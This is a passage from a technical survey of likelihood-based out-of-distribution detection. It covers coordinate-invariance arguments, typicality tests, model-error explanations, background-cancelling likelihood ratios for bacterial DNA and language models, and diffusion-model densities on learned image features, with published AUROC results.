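The two engineers' detectors rank the dark and bright images in opposite orders, from most to least likely to be out-of-distribution. Yet both detectors use the exact density, and either engineer's brightness value can be computed from the other's.

Le Lan and Dinh prove that if P has positive density everywhere, then for practically any ranking of the inputs, some continuous invertible recoding gives densities with that ranking. This recoding only has to stretch and squeeze one coordinate. In two or more dimensions, a recoding can change the densities of individual points while leaving P as a whole unchanged. For example, twisting part of the plane can exchange the densities of a point near the centre and a point far out, while P is still the standard Gaussian.

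They hold that, with unlimited data, whether something is an anomaly should not depend on its encoding. Density thresholds violate this principle. Dropping the nuisance attributes does not solve this, because the argument also applies to a short summary with one axis for each relevant attribute.

Zhang and colleagues reply that recoding cannot re-rank every pair of inputs. If P can never produce an input, that input has zero density in every coordinate system, so no recoding can rank it above an input that P does produce. The region where P has probability is called its support. If CIFAR-10 photographs and house numbers have disjoint supports, flagging inputs with low true density separates them perfectly in any coordinate system.

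Le Lan and Dinh doubt that the supports are disjoint, because adding even slight Gaussian noise to either dataset would make every image possible, and because anomalies may well have positive probability under P. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that disjointness can't be tested. Their reply also concerns the true density, but an operator has only a fitted one. A normalizing flow such as Glow gives every image a positive density, so a recoding can change how it ranks any two images.

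The choice of coordinates can't fully explain why pixel models fail. PixelCNN treats colour values as whole numbers and computes actual probabilities, which don't change when someone recodes the image. It still failed in the same way as Glow in 2018.

These results affect discrete and continuous summaries differently. When the values are discrete, p(s) is a probability, and renaming the values doesn't change it. But it does depend on where someone chooses to draw the boundaries between values. In the pet example, "dog" had probability 1/2 and took 1 bit. If the summary instead distinguished 128 equally common dog breeds, each would take 8 bits, and the earlier 5-bit threshold would flag every dog. Le Lan and Dinh still regard this as an improvement over densities, because a partition is a deliberate and visible choice.

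If the summary is continuous, such as a vector of features from an encoder, rescaling or rotating the features multiplies the density by the same factor everywhere, so inputs keep their order when ranked by density. A nonlinear change of coordinates can alter that order. A detector that thresholds the density of learned features therefore depends on how the encoder spaces its inputs. Le Lan and Dinh recommend using the ratio of two densities, because a change of coordinates multiplies both by the same factor at any given point, and the factor cancels. The operator must then choose the second density explicitly. Thresholding p(s) alone is equivalent to choosing a second density that is uniform in the current coordinates.

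### The typical-set explanation

Researchers still disagree about whether the high likelihoods of house numbers are an error. The likelihoods may be correct, and looking for low likelihood may be the wrong test. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) took this view in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, a year after several of them had reported the problem.

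The argument starts from the fact that a standard Gaussian in d dimensions has its highest density at the centre, but its samples almost always lie about √d away. For 3,072 dimensions this distance is about 55, and the density at the centre is about 10⁶⁶⁷ times higher than where the samples lie. Samples almost never land near the centre because that region has so little volume compared with the shell around it. Similarly, in the 2018 experiments, a model of clothing images assigned an all-black image the highest density of any input tried, but never generated such an image.

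The typical set makes this precise. It contains the sequences of inputs whose average −log p is within some tolerance ε of the entropy of P, which is the expected value of −log p. For long enough sequences it contains nearly all of the probability. Nalisnick and colleagues turned the definition into a test for a batch of M inputs:

1. Compute the average of −log p over the training set, as an estimate of the entropy.
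2. Draw many random batches of size M from held-out in-distribution data, and record how far each batch's average lies from that estimate.
3. Set the threshold at the distance that 99% of these batches stay within.
4. Flag a new batch if its average lies further away, in either direction.

Unlike Bishop's recipe, this method flags likelihoods that are too high. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, it caught 42% of SVHN batches of two images and all batches of ten, while flagging about 1% of in-distribution batches. Larger batches should work better because averaging reduces the spread within each dataset while the gap between the datasets stays the same. But an operator who must judge each image as it arrives cannot average over a batch.

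The test fails where the likelihoods of the two datasets coincide. With Glow trained on celebrity faces, CIFAR-10 images had an average likelihood closer to the training average than unseen faces did, so no threshold could work. With PixelCNN trained on clothing, the test flagged only 1% of batches of 25 letters from the NotMNIST dataset, although it flagged all of them with Glow or a variational autoencoder. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, it flagged only about 20% of batches of 150 CIFAR-100 images. Proposition 1 predicts such failures for any score computed from log p. In the two-dimensional example, the typical set is a ring around the origin, and Q and R have exactly as many points in it as P.

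Later measurements also weaken the analogy with a Gaussian. Guth, Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli (2025), in *Learning normalized image densities via dual score matching*, trained a model that computes the density of small greyscale ImageNet photographs. If photographs behaved like samples from a high-dimensional Gaussian, they would all have nearly the same density. Across 50,000 test images, the densities differed by a factor of up to about 10¹⁴⁰⁰⁰. Two models trained on separate sets of 100,000 images gave nearly identical values, so chance differences in the training data don't explain the range, though both models could share a bias. The most probable photographs showed small objects on blank backgrounds, and the least probable were densely textured. A two-sided test on single images must therefore either accept an enormous range of likelihoods or flag ordinary pictures of small objects on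 blank backgrounds.

### The all-ones sequence

Zhang and colleagues object that the typical set is an arbitrary boundary for in-distribution data. They consider a long sequence of independent digits, each 1 with probability 0.75 and 0 otherwise. Typical sequences contain about 75% ones. The all-ones sequence is the most probable one, but it lies outside the typical set, so a typicality test flags it.

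Among sequences of 100 digits, the all-ones sequence has probability 3 × 10⁻¹³, about 850 billion times that of any particular sequence with 75 ones. If we replace one such 75-ones sequence in the typical set with the all-ones sequence, the new set is the same size and has a higher total probability. Being small and containing nearly all the probability therefore can't be a reason to prefer the original set. The typical set's distinguishing property is that its members are almost equally probable, and Zhang and colleagues see no reason why a detector should need this.

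The objection is sound, but specifying the out-distribution largely resolves the puzzle. If the alternative source produces ones 90% of the time, the likelihood ratio for the all-ones sequence is (0.9/0.75)¹⁰⁰, or about 80 million, which makes it the most suspicious sequence possible. If the alternative is a fair coin, the ratio is (0.5/0.75)¹⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁻¹⁸, and the same sequence is the least suspicious. In both cases the only relevant attribute is the number of ones. A count of 100 has probability 3 × 10⁻¹³ under P, while a count of 75 has probability 0.09, because about 2 × 10²³ sequences share it. The typicality test flags the all-ones sequence because it effectively uses the count as its summary, and a count of 100 is unusual. Using the count is reasonable if the operator fears a source biased in either direction, but the typical set by itself gives no other reason to use it.

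Zhang and colleagues also object that the typical-set explanation requires overlapping supports, so images of house numbers would have to be possible, if very rare, samples from the CIFAR-10 distribution. No detector could then be perfect, and a wrong model could detect outliers better than the true one, for instance if its errors happened to make its density proportional to p/q.

They demonstrated the second consequence by treating a published Glow model as the true distribution and training a smaller Glow briefly on 40,000 of its samples. The smaller model fitted worse (3.67 bits per dimension against 3.45) but separated the samples from celebrity faces slightly better (AUROC 0.98 against 0.96).

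These consequences are odd, but they hardly refute the explanation. If one in 65,536 draws from the CIFAR-10 distribution were a house number, and the two distributions did not otherwise overlap, the best possible AUROC would still be 0.99999. Overlap matters in practice only when it is large, as it is for P and Q in the plane.

### The estimation-error explanation

Zhang and colleagues think it more plausible that the supports are disjoint and the models are wrong. The true density of a house number under CIFAR-10 would then be zero, and the high density Glow assigns it would be a mistake. But these models generate convincing photographs and never seem to generate house numbers, so the mistake would have to be very small.

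A very small error in a fitted model can be enough to make it assign higher probability to out-of-distribution inputs than to in-distribution ones. Suppose the training distribution P is uniform over 10⁶ inputs, and the out-of-distribution Q has its support on 10⁴ other inputs. If the model moves 1% of the probability from P's inputs and spreads it evenly over Q's, each of Q's inputs gets probability 10⁻⁶, while P's inputs get 0.99 × 10⁻⁶ on average.

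| | True probability of each input | Model's probability of each input | Model's total probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| P's 10⁶ inputs | 10⁻⁶ | 0.99 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.99 |
| Q's 10⁴ inputs | 0 | 10⁻⁶ | 0.01 |

Every OOD input is now more probable than every in-distribution input, so the AUROC is 0. Yet 99% of the model's samples come from P, and its average log-likelihood on in-distribution data (in natural logarithms) is −13.8255, compared with −13.8155 for the true distribution. If Q had only 100 inputs, an error of 0.01% would reverse the ranking, and the average would be −13.8156, a gap too small to notice when comparing generative models.

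The example applies to images if the out-distribution occupies much less space than the in-distribution. Zhang and colleagues find this plausible because far more pixel combinations produce texture than smooth surfaces. They suspect both the design of the models and the usual training objective. Maximum-likelihood training heavily penalises a model for giving real data almost no probability, but barely penalises it for assigning a little probability elsewhere.

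They also trained PixelCNN++ to give high likelihoods to in-distribution images (here clothing) and low ones to OOD images (handwritten digits), as Kirichenko and colleagues had done with a flow. The AUROC rose from 0.097 to 1.000, while the average log-likelihood of unseen clothing fell only from −1,550 to −1,562. So PixelCNN++ can fit clothing nearly as well and also rank these datasets correctly, though training it to do so required examples of the OOD images. On this view, when the typicality test works, it does so by compensating for a known error in the model, which gives some unfamiliar images too much probability.

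Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, agree that the supports are probably disjoint and that the model gives the OOD region very little total probability. They disagree that poor fit is the cause, because flows also give their own generated samples lower likelihoods than OOD images. This evidence doesn't seem decisive, because the model in the table would behave the same way. 99% of its samples each have probability 0.99 × 10⁻⁶, while every OOD input has probability 10⁻⁶.

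Their own explanation is that simple images can vary in fewer directions. Probability is roughly density times volume, and a region that is thin in many directions has little volume. In their three-dimensional example, the in-distribution cluster is a flat disc and the OOD cluster is a thin needle. If the needle contains a thousandth of the probability and is 10,000 times thinner than the disc is wide, its central density is about ten times higher than the disc's.

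This suggests measuring the local intrinsic dimension, the number of directions in which an image can vary without becoming unlikely under the model. Kamkari and colleagues accept an image only if both its likelihood and this dimension are high. For a flow trained on CIFAR-10, adding the dimension raised the AUROC from 0.063 to 0.936 on SVHN and from 0.391 to 0.655 on CelebA. These figures assume the best pair of thresholds at each false-alarm rate, but an operator would have to choose the thresholds without seeing any OOD inputs. Neither the likelihood nor the dimension describes what is in the picture, which may be why CelebA's celebrity faces remain difficult.

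### What a summary cures

If the high likelihoods are correct, modeling the summary removes their cause. In the identity that Kim and Yoon use, the entropy difference between CIFAR-10 and SVHN was about 4,322 bits in the wrong direction. The identity also holds for summaries. A summary with eleven values (ten classes and "something else") has an entropy of at most 3.5 bits, so the entropy difference cannot exceed 3.5 bits.

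This benefit shrinks as the summary grows. Suppose an encoder produces 512 features that are independent standard Gaussians on in-distribution data. The density at the centre of the feature space is then about 10¹¹¹ times higher than where the in-distribution data lie, so a density threshold would classify an input with all its features near zero as in-distribution.

If the high likelihoods are an estimation error, a summary can make the error harmless without correcting it. In the example with 10⁶ and 10⁴ inputs, let s(x) record only which of the two groups an input belongs to. The same faulty model gives the groups total probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, so encoding s(x) takes 0.01 bits for an in-distribution input and 6.6 bits for an OOD input. The AUROC rises from 0 to 1, although the model still wrongly gives Q's inputs positive probability. With real images, it is infeasible to sum a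 pixel model's probabilities over every picture of a truck, so the practical approach is to compute s(x) for each training image and fit a new, much smaller model to the results.

That approach relies on s(x) being right for inputs unlike anything in training. A person can see that a house number is not a truck, but a trained encoder has to extrapolate, and that weakness is why OOD detection is needed. Zhang and colleagues make the same criticism of detectors based on classifiers. If an encoder gives house numbers the same features as trucks, even a perfect density model of those features will accept the house numbers.

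## Bacterial DNA: cancelling irrelevant detail with a second model

A detector can also model the whole input instead of a summary of it. In *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019) did this, then subtracted the log-likelihood of a second model, which captures mainly the irrelevant detail, from that of the first. They developed the method for DNA and then tried it on images.

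### Reads from undiscovered bacteria

A laboratory can look for an infection by sequencing the DNA in a blood sample and using a classifier to name the bacterium each fragment came from. The classifier can only name bacteria that have already been catalogued, but Ren and colleagues cite estimates that 60% to 80% of genomic sequences belong to bacteria that are still unknown.

Their dataset uses discovery dates to imitate this. Ten genera known before 2011, including *Salmonella* and *Staphylococcus*, are in-distribution. Sixty genera discovered between 2011 and 2016 are used for tuning, and sixty discovered later are used for the final OOD test. Each input is a read of 250 letters, each A, C, G or T.

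The main model is an LSTM, a recurrent network that predicts each letter from those before it. Its likelihood gave an AUROC of only 0.626 and depended heavily on the read's GC-content, the share of letters that are G or C. GC-content ranges from 16.5% to 75% across bacterial genomes, so a read from a new genus could get a high likelihood just for being rich in G and C.

### Subtracting the background

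Ren and colleagues assume that an input x consists of a background part x_B and a relevant part x_S, and that the two are independent, so p(x) = p(x_B) · p(x_S). They can't tell which letters belong to which part, so they can't compute p(x_S) directly. Instead, they train a second model, p₀, on copies of the training reads in which each letter is changed to one of the other three with probability μ.

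Mutation destroys long patterns much faster than it changes the overall composition. At μ = 0.2, a ten-letter pattern survives intact with probability 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, while a GC-content of 60% falls only to about 57%. The score is the difference between the two log-likelihoods (with the sign chosen here so that higher means more suspicious):

log p₀(x) − log p(x) = [log p₀(x_B) − log p(x_B)] + [log p₀(x_S) − log p(x_S)]

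If both models predict the background equally well, the first bracket is zero. For example, suppose a read from a new genus is richer in G and C than one from a known genus, so its background takes 20 fewer bits under both models. The difference cancels when one model's total is subtracted from the other's.

| Bits needed | Background, either model | Relevant part, main model | Relevant part, second model | Total, main model | Total, second model | Score |
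|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known genus | 480 | 6 | 14 | 486 | 494 | −8 |
| New genus | 460 | 16 | 14 | 476 | 474 | 2 |

The main model assigns the new read a probability 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times that of the known read, even though it predicts the relevant part of the new read less well than that of the known read. Subtracting the second model's bits from the main model's ranks the two reads correctly.

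The cancellation is only approximate. If background letters were independent draws with a GC-content of 60%, replacing an A or T with a G or C would raise the log-likelihood by 0.58 bits under the main model and 0.43 bits under a model trained at μ = 0.2, so about a quarter of the GC effect would remain. On the real reads, however, Ren and colleagues found the score roughly independent of GC-content.

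| In-distribution vs OOD | AUROC of the likelihood | AUROC of the ratio | Usual best mutation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known vs new bacteria | 0.626 | 0.755 | 0.1 |
| Clothing vs handwritten digits | 0.089 | 0.994 | 0.3 |
| CIFAR-10 vs SVHN | 0.095 | 0.931 | 0.1 |

The first two ratios also use a penalty on large weights in the second model. With mutation alone, they scored 0.732 and 0.973. For clothing, the likelihood had mostly tracked the share of black pixels (correlation 0.85), while the ratio depended more on the garment's pixels.

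In 2019 the ratio outscored every other method compared on the DNA data, including the best classifier-based detector, which scored 0.697. It was still weak, because catching 80% of reads from new genera meant wrongly flagging 47% of reads from known ones. On *Leclercia* and *Lelliottia*, the two new genera genetically closest to the training data, the ratio scored 0.514 and 0.535, hardly better than guessing. An ensemble of twenty classifiers, which had learned to tell related genera apart, scored 0.807 and 0.866 on the same two.

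### The second model chooses the summary

Features that both models predict equally well do not affect the score. Choosing the second model therefore amounts to choosing a summary of the input, without having to write that summary down. Training the second model on mutated inputs cancels the effect of letter frequencies in DNA and large blank areas in images, so the score depends on the patterns that mutation breaks.

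The file compressor that Serrà and colleagues used to correct for complexity also acts as a second model. It cancels the effect of any smoothness and repetition that the file format can compress. It needs no training, whereas Ren and colleagues have to train a new background model for every dataset and choose its mutation rate and weight penalty.

In *Understanding Anomaly Detection with Deep Invertible Networks through Hierarchies of Distributions*, Schirrmeister, Ball and colleagues (2020) trained the second model on 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of pictures of all kinds. This cancels the local colour and texture statistics that photographs have in common. It also cancels some information about common objects, because a general image model learns a little about them too. The remaining features are those that make an image more typical of the first model's training set than of photographs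 in general.

They compared these choices with Glow as the main model:

| In-distribution vs OOD | No second model | PNG compressor | Glow trained on general images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 vs SVHN | 0.088 | 0.754 | 0.939 |
| CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100 | 0.517 | 0.573 | 0.668 |
| SVHN vs CIFAR-10 | 0.983 | 0.744 | 1.000 |
| Average over nine pairs | 0.613 | 0.730 | 0.857 |

In the third row, subtracting the compressed size made detection worse. House numbers were the in-distribution data, so complexity was useful evidence, and the subtraction removed much of it. Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) report the same weakness in *Resultant* for another family of ratios, which compare different layers of a variational autoencoder. Those ratios do better than the plain likelihood on the well-known hard pairs but worse when the datasets swap roles.

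The second model's architecture also matters. When Schirrmeister and colleagues kept the general images but replaced the second Glow with a PixelCNN++, the AUROC on CIFAR-10 against SVHN fell from 0.939 to 0.166. The entropy identity from the pixel models, which Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, also apply to ratios, helps to explain this. For inputs from a distribution Q, a main model M and a second model R, the average score is

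D(Q‖M) − D(Q‖R)

The entropy of Q cancels, but the extra bits that R needs to encode samples from Q now make detection harder, so R should fit the OOD inputs about as well as it fits the in-distribution ones. PixelCNN++ improves on Glow much more for CIFAR photographs than for house numbers, so subtracting its bits made the CIFAR photographs look anomalous.

Schirrmeister and colleagues also found a way to discard low-level detail without a second model. Glow's architecture outputs noise at three scales, and the last scale happens to carry most of the information about the object. When they combined the last-scale output of one image with the earlier outputs of another, the resulting image showed the first image's object. Using only the last scale's contribution to the likelihood gave an AUROC of 0.929 on SVHN and 0.600 on CIFAR-100, with CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution dataset.

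### The second model as a stand-in for the out-distribution

Zhang and Wischik (2022) argue in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* that these ratios do more than correct a faulty likelihood. They treat the second model as a proxy for the unknown p_ood in the optimal ratio p_ood/p_id. Bishop's proxy is a constant, and Ren and colleagues' is the distribution of mutated inputs. A compressor that needs L(x) bits for an input implies a proxy proportional to 2^(−L(x)).

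This view also needs no independent definition of "semantic" content, because Zhang and Wischik define the semantics of the in-distribution as the features that the proxy lacks.

Nearly any score can be written as a ratio, so the unification does not prove that all these detectors are sound.

For any score S, a proxy proportional to e^{S(x)} · p_id(x) can be divided by p_id(x) to give a ratio that ranks inputs exactly as S does, provided the product has a finite total over all inputs. Zhang and Wischik apply this construction to the entropy of a classifier's predicted labels, and know of no work on what the resulting proxy looks like. The ratio is optimal only if the OOD inputs come from the proxy. They leave open how to find a proxy that works for many out-distributions.

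The two interpretations of the second model lead to different advice. If it is meant to cancel the background, it should capture the background and nothing else. If it stands in for the out-distribution, it should match the expected OOD inputs as closely as possible. In a brain-scan test by Schirrmeister and colleagues, the closer proxy performed better. One type of MRI scan was in-distribution and three other types were OOD. The likelihood scored 0.533, the ratio to a model of general images 0.683, and the ratio to a model of all four scan types 0.783. That last model was trained on the OOD types, which an operator often can't arrange.

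Detection depends on how the likelihood ratio is estimated as well as on the choice of proxy. As a baseline in their 2019 experiments, Ren and colleagues trained a classifier to tell original inputs from mutated ones. The log-odds of an ideal classifier equal the log-likelihood ratio, so the baseline should have matched the pair of generative models, but it scored 0.635 on DNA and 0.455 on clothing against digits. Both approaches estimate the same ratio, but they extrapolate differently to inputs that resemble neither training set. *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) also estimates the ratio with a classifier, but it works on features and uses a separate collection of outliers as the proxy.

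### When the background and the content are correlated

The derivation assumed that background and relevant content are independent, which *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (2021) also assumes for language. Without independence, the relevant term becomes p(x_S | x_B), so the score depends on the background again.

Suppose the training photographs show ships at sea and camels in deserts, and only one sea photograph in 1,024 shows a camel. Given a sea background, the main model assigns a camel 10 bits. A second model, which captures only backgrounds and treats ship and camel as equally likely, assigns it 1 bit. A camel at sea therefore scores 10 − 1 = 9, while a camel in a desert scores about −1. For an operator who regards the background as a nuisance attribute, the high score is a false alarm, although the camel and the sea are both familiar.

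Angdembay (2026), in *How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?*, found this kind of dependence in a detector that reads simulated workplace logs. A fine-tuned language model predicts a text describing one employee's day, and poor predictions raise the anomaly score. The text has labelled fields, so its parts can be separated exactly, which Ren and colleagues could only approximate. Scoring every field gave an AUROC of 0.663, compared with 0.464 for the employee's profile alone and 0.843 for the behaviour alone. But the model still read the profile before predicting the behaviour, and it predicted the same behaviour less well when given another employee's profile.

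The background can also be worth keeping when it correlates with genus. Related bacteria tend to have similar GC-content, so unusual GC-content is some evidence of a new genus, and a ratio that fully cancels GC-content discards that evidence.

Ye, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Local Background Features Matter in Out-of-Distribution Detection*, instead suppress the background inside a single network. They extract background features from ordinary training images and train the network to make these features small. OOD images often have similar backgrounds, which would otherwise make the network's predictions overconfident.

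### Setting the mutation rate without OOD examples

*Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), an introduction to the field, objects that users of the ratio must first discover their data's background statistics. With mutated inputs, this means choosing the mutation rate μ. If μ is too low, the second model also learns the relevant patterns, and the ratio cancels them. If it is too high, the second model no longer matches the background.

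Ren and colleagues normally tuned μ on OOD data different from the final test data, but they also tried tuning it without any real OOD data. They mutated held-out in-distribution reads at a 10% rate, treated them as OOD, and chose the settings that detected them best. They used 10% because bacterial genomes are on average about 96% identical within a genus and 90% within a family. This procedure selected the same settings as tuning on the real genera from 2011 to 2016.

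The result for images is less reassuring. The settings chosen using clothing images mutated at 2% as simulated OOD data (μ = 0.1 with a strong weight penalty) had an AUROC of 0.989 on the simulated data and 0.958 on handwritten digits, but only 0.414 on the letters of NotMNIST, which is worse than guessing. Simulated anomalies can replace real ones only if they differ from normal data in the right ways, and choosing them for DNA took biological knowledge.

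### Ratios between two language models

For text, suitable pairs of models often exist already, because developers take base language models trained on a vast range of text and fine-tune them on narrower domains. *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) divides the base model's probability for a text by the fine-tuned model's. This makes human language in general the proxy for unfamiliar text, which is a much better guess than random characters. An earlier study found this ratio inferior to another method, but it used GPT-2, a far smaller model.

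These are their results with the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, without any OOD examples in training:

| In-distribution vs OOD | Likelihood | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup posts vs sentences from film reviews | 0.008 | 1.000 |
| Newsgroup posts vs full film reviews | 0.755 | 1.000 |
| Supported vs unsupported requests to an assistant (CLINC150) | 0.821 | 0.917 |
| Ordinary vs spam emails (Enron) | 0.721 | 0.991 |
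| Ordinary vs spam text messages | 0.960 | 0.866 |

The first row shows the same failure seen in pixel models. Newsgroup posts are much longer than single sentences, and every extra word lowers the probability of a text. Length affects both models similarly, so the ratio largely cancels its effect.

In the last row, the ratio partly cancels a useful signal, the deliberate misspellings spammers use to get past filters. The base model also assigns low probability to these misspellings, so they raise the score less than they should. When Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the second model on spam, the AUROC rose to 1.000, but this requires examples of what the operator wants to catch.

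The ratio was also unreliable on short questions. For a Llama 2 model fine-tuned on mathematics, the ratio on the question alone scored 0.130 at separating maths problems from general yes-or-no questions. Computing it on the model's answer instead raised the score to 0.614, and conditioning the answer on the question raised it to 0.751. For a legal model facing the same yes-or-no questions, the ratio on the answer alone scored 0.888, while the conditional version scored only 0.131. So even with both models fixed, the operator has to choose which part of the text to score.

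The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) lists the ratio among current detection methods for language models. In *Trust The Typical*, Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) object that it takes a lot of computation and relies on the assumption that the base model covers every anomaly. The misspelled spam supports the second objection. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) works in a similar setting but replaces the fine-tuned model with a much lighter model of how the language model's internal activations change from layer to layer.

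## ImageNet: fitting the density to learned features

Discarding unwanted detail before fitting a density is more direct than modeling it twice and canceling it with a likelihood ratio. A pretrained encoder maps each image x to a feature vector z, and a generative model learns the distribution of z from in-distribution images alone. The detector flags an image as out-of-distribution if p(z) is low. The encoder's features determine which attributes the model can capture, so nobody has to list them.

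### Early attempts

Bishop's method took summaries of this kind as input. Morningstar, Ham and colleagues (2020) note in *Density of States Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection* that his inputs were short feature vectors, and suggest that his success may have depended on this.

In 2020, Kirichenko and colleagues fitted the flow RealNVP to 1,792 features from EfficientNet, a classifier trained on ImageNet. With celebrity faces or house numbers as the in-distribution data, the AUROC was close to 1. With CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution data and house numbers as the out-of-distribution data, it was only 0.73, though still far higher than for flows fitted to pixels. Each image has 3,072 colour values, less than twice the number of features, so the smaller input alone probably doesn't explain the improvement.

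Cook, Lavoie and Waslander (2024), in *Feature Density Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Normalizing Flows*, fitted a flow to features of ImageNet-1K, the thousand-class version of ImageNet. With features from ResNet-50, a convolutional classifier, the flow had an AUROC of 0.982 against pictures of textures but only 0.725 against pictures of places. They also chose to discard one attribute, the length of the feature vector, because it mainly reflects the classifier's confidence. Rescaling every vector to length 1 raised the AUROC from 0.577 to 0.859 in a test of CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100.

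### How a diffusion model gives a likelihood

Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations* that likelihood is a sound score and that its failures come from computing it in image space. In that space, backgrounds and low-level features dominate the likelihood, and distances between images are a poor measure of how similar their content is. If we shift a photograph of a dog sideways, its pixels may differ more from the original than from a picture of something else in similar colours. Images therefore cluster by colour, brightness and texture, whereas a good encoder places images with similar content close together.

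Their detector is a diffusion model of features. Training adds Gaussian noise to the feature vectors in gradually increasing amounts, from time t = 0 to t = 1. A network s(z, t) learns the direction in which the log density of the noisy vectors rises fastest, and how steeply. The probability-flow equation then replaces the random noising with a smooth, deterministic motion that has the same distribution of vectors at every time:

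dz/dt = f(z, t) − ½ g(t)² s(z, t)

Here f is the non-random part of the noising process and g is the strength of the noise. The motion carries a feature vector z(0) to a point z(1) in a nearly standard Gaussian, whose density p₁ has a simple formula. The likelihood follows by accounting for the stretching along the way, as in a normalizing flow:

log p(z(0)) = log p₁(z(1)) + (total log stretching along the path)

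Suppose there is one feature, with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1 on in-distribution images, and the motion stretches it by a factor of 10. A value of 0.1 moves to 1, where the natural log of the density is −1.4. Adding ln 10 ≈ 2.3 to account for the stretching gives the original value a log density of 0.9. A value of 0.5 moves to 5 and gets a log density of −13.4 + 2.3 = −11.1, so it looks far more suspicious. With hundreds of features, computing the stretching exactly is slow, so Ding and colleagues estimate it with random probes. Training took about 12 minutes on one graphics card.

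If the encoder is a classifier, the diffusion model can also take the predicted class c as an input. The detector then uses p(z | c), which measures how typical the features are of a truck, for example, rather than of images in general. Because c is computed from z, p(z) = p(c) · p(z | c). ImageNet's thousand classes are about equally common, so with perfect models p(z) and p(z | c) would rank images almost identically. Any large improvement must therefore come from making the density easier to fit.

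### The ImageNet benchmark

Ding and colleagues used ImageNet-1K as the in-distribution data and four OOD datasets: varied photographs (OpenImage-O), textures, species photographs (iNaturalist) and ImageNet-O, which they class as the nearest to ImageNet-1K. With a vision transformer (ViT) as the encoder, the class-conditioned diffusion model had an average AUROC of 0.9635, practically the same as the 0.9623 of ViM, the best earlier method. The diffusion model's advantage was clearer without class labels, when it scored 0.952 and the best alternative scored 0.929.

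The near-OOD result calls for some caution because this ViT was trained on ImageNet-21K, a larger collection that is also the source of ImageNet-O's images. The encoder may therefore have learned labels for many of the objects that the detector was supposed to flag as OOD.

Results varied much more between encoders than between detectors. The table gives average AUROCs obtained without class labels. The nearest-neighbour detector measures how far an image's features lie from those of similar training images, without fitting a density.

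| Encoder | What it learned to do | Diffusion likelihood | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | Predict labels | 0.952 | 0.925 |
| DeiT | Predict labels | 0.829 | 0.855 |
| ResNet-50d (convolutional) | Predict labels | 0.832 | 0.897 |
| BiT (convolutional) | Predict labels | 0.817 | 0.852 |
| MAE | Fill in hidden parts of an image | 0.638 | 0.666 |
| DINO | Give similar features to different views of an image | 0.872 | 0.873 |
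| DINOv2 | Similar to DINO, with far more images | 0.932 | 0.931 |

Class labels raised the likelihood's AUROC on the convolutional encoders by only about 0.01. Ding and colleagues suggest that these encoders have too many features for the diffusion model (2,048 or more, against 768 for ViT), and that the features have lopsided distributions because the network sets negative values to zero. These properties may explain why nearest neighbours did better on the same features. But they can't explain DeiT's result, because DeiT has the same architecture and number of features as ViT, so the difference between those two encoders must come from their training.

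In *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025) found a similar weakness with ResNet-18, a smaller convolutional classifier. They used a variational diffusion model, which learns its own noise schedule, and compared it with leading detectors from the OpenOOD benchmark. ImageNet-200 contains 200 of ImageNet's classes. "Near" datasets resemble the in-distribution images more than "far" ones do.

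| Score on ResNet-18 features | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet-200, near | ImageNet-200, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion likelihood | 0.873 | 0.917 | 0.522 | 0.638 |
| Density of the end point z(1) only | 0.894 | 0.925 | 0.591 | 0.711 |
| Simple Gaussian | 0.692 | 0.754 | 0.709 | 0.772 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.906 | 0.930 | 0.816 | 0.932 |

The likelihood is competitive on CIFAR-10, but on ImageNet-200 it is barely better than guessing for near datasets and does worse than a Gaussian that treats every feature as independent. Nearest neighbours worked well on the same features, so the features did contain the necessary information. Järve and colleagues suspect that their diffusion model was too small or needed longer training.

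They also conjecture that some transformation of the features can always make the OOD inputs uniformly distributed, in which case thresholding the density is optimal. Finding that transformation would require knowing the OOD inputs.

It remains unclear how closely the model should fit the features. In one of Cook and colleagues' experiments, the AUROC on CIFAR-10 against SVHN fell from 0.961 at the start of training to 0.844 after a thousand passes through the data. Ding and colleagues found the opposite with DINOv2 features. Models that fitted held-out ImageNet images better also detected OOD images better. Cook and colleagues' flow had overfitted by the end of training, which may explain part of the disagreement.

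### Modelling a few statistics

Another option is to keep the pixel model and summarize each image with a few statistics that the model computes. Morningstar and colleagues call their version density-of-states estimation (DoSE), after the physics term for how many states of a system share a given property, such as energy. They train a generative model on images, compute several statistics for each training image, and fit a simple density to them. They treat an image as suspicious if its statistics are rare, even when its likelihood is high.

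With Glow, DoSE uses three statistics: the log density of the noise that the flow produces, the log of the stretching, and their sum, the log-likelihood. Suppose a familiar face has a noise term of −100 and a stretching term of 40, while an unfamiliar image has −80 and 20. Both have a log-likelihood of −60, but the two terms easily distinguish them. With a Glow trained on celebrity faces, a typicality test on the log-likelihood had an AUROC of 0.634 against CIFAR-10, while DoSE reached 0.949 by fitting a boundary around the three statistics together.

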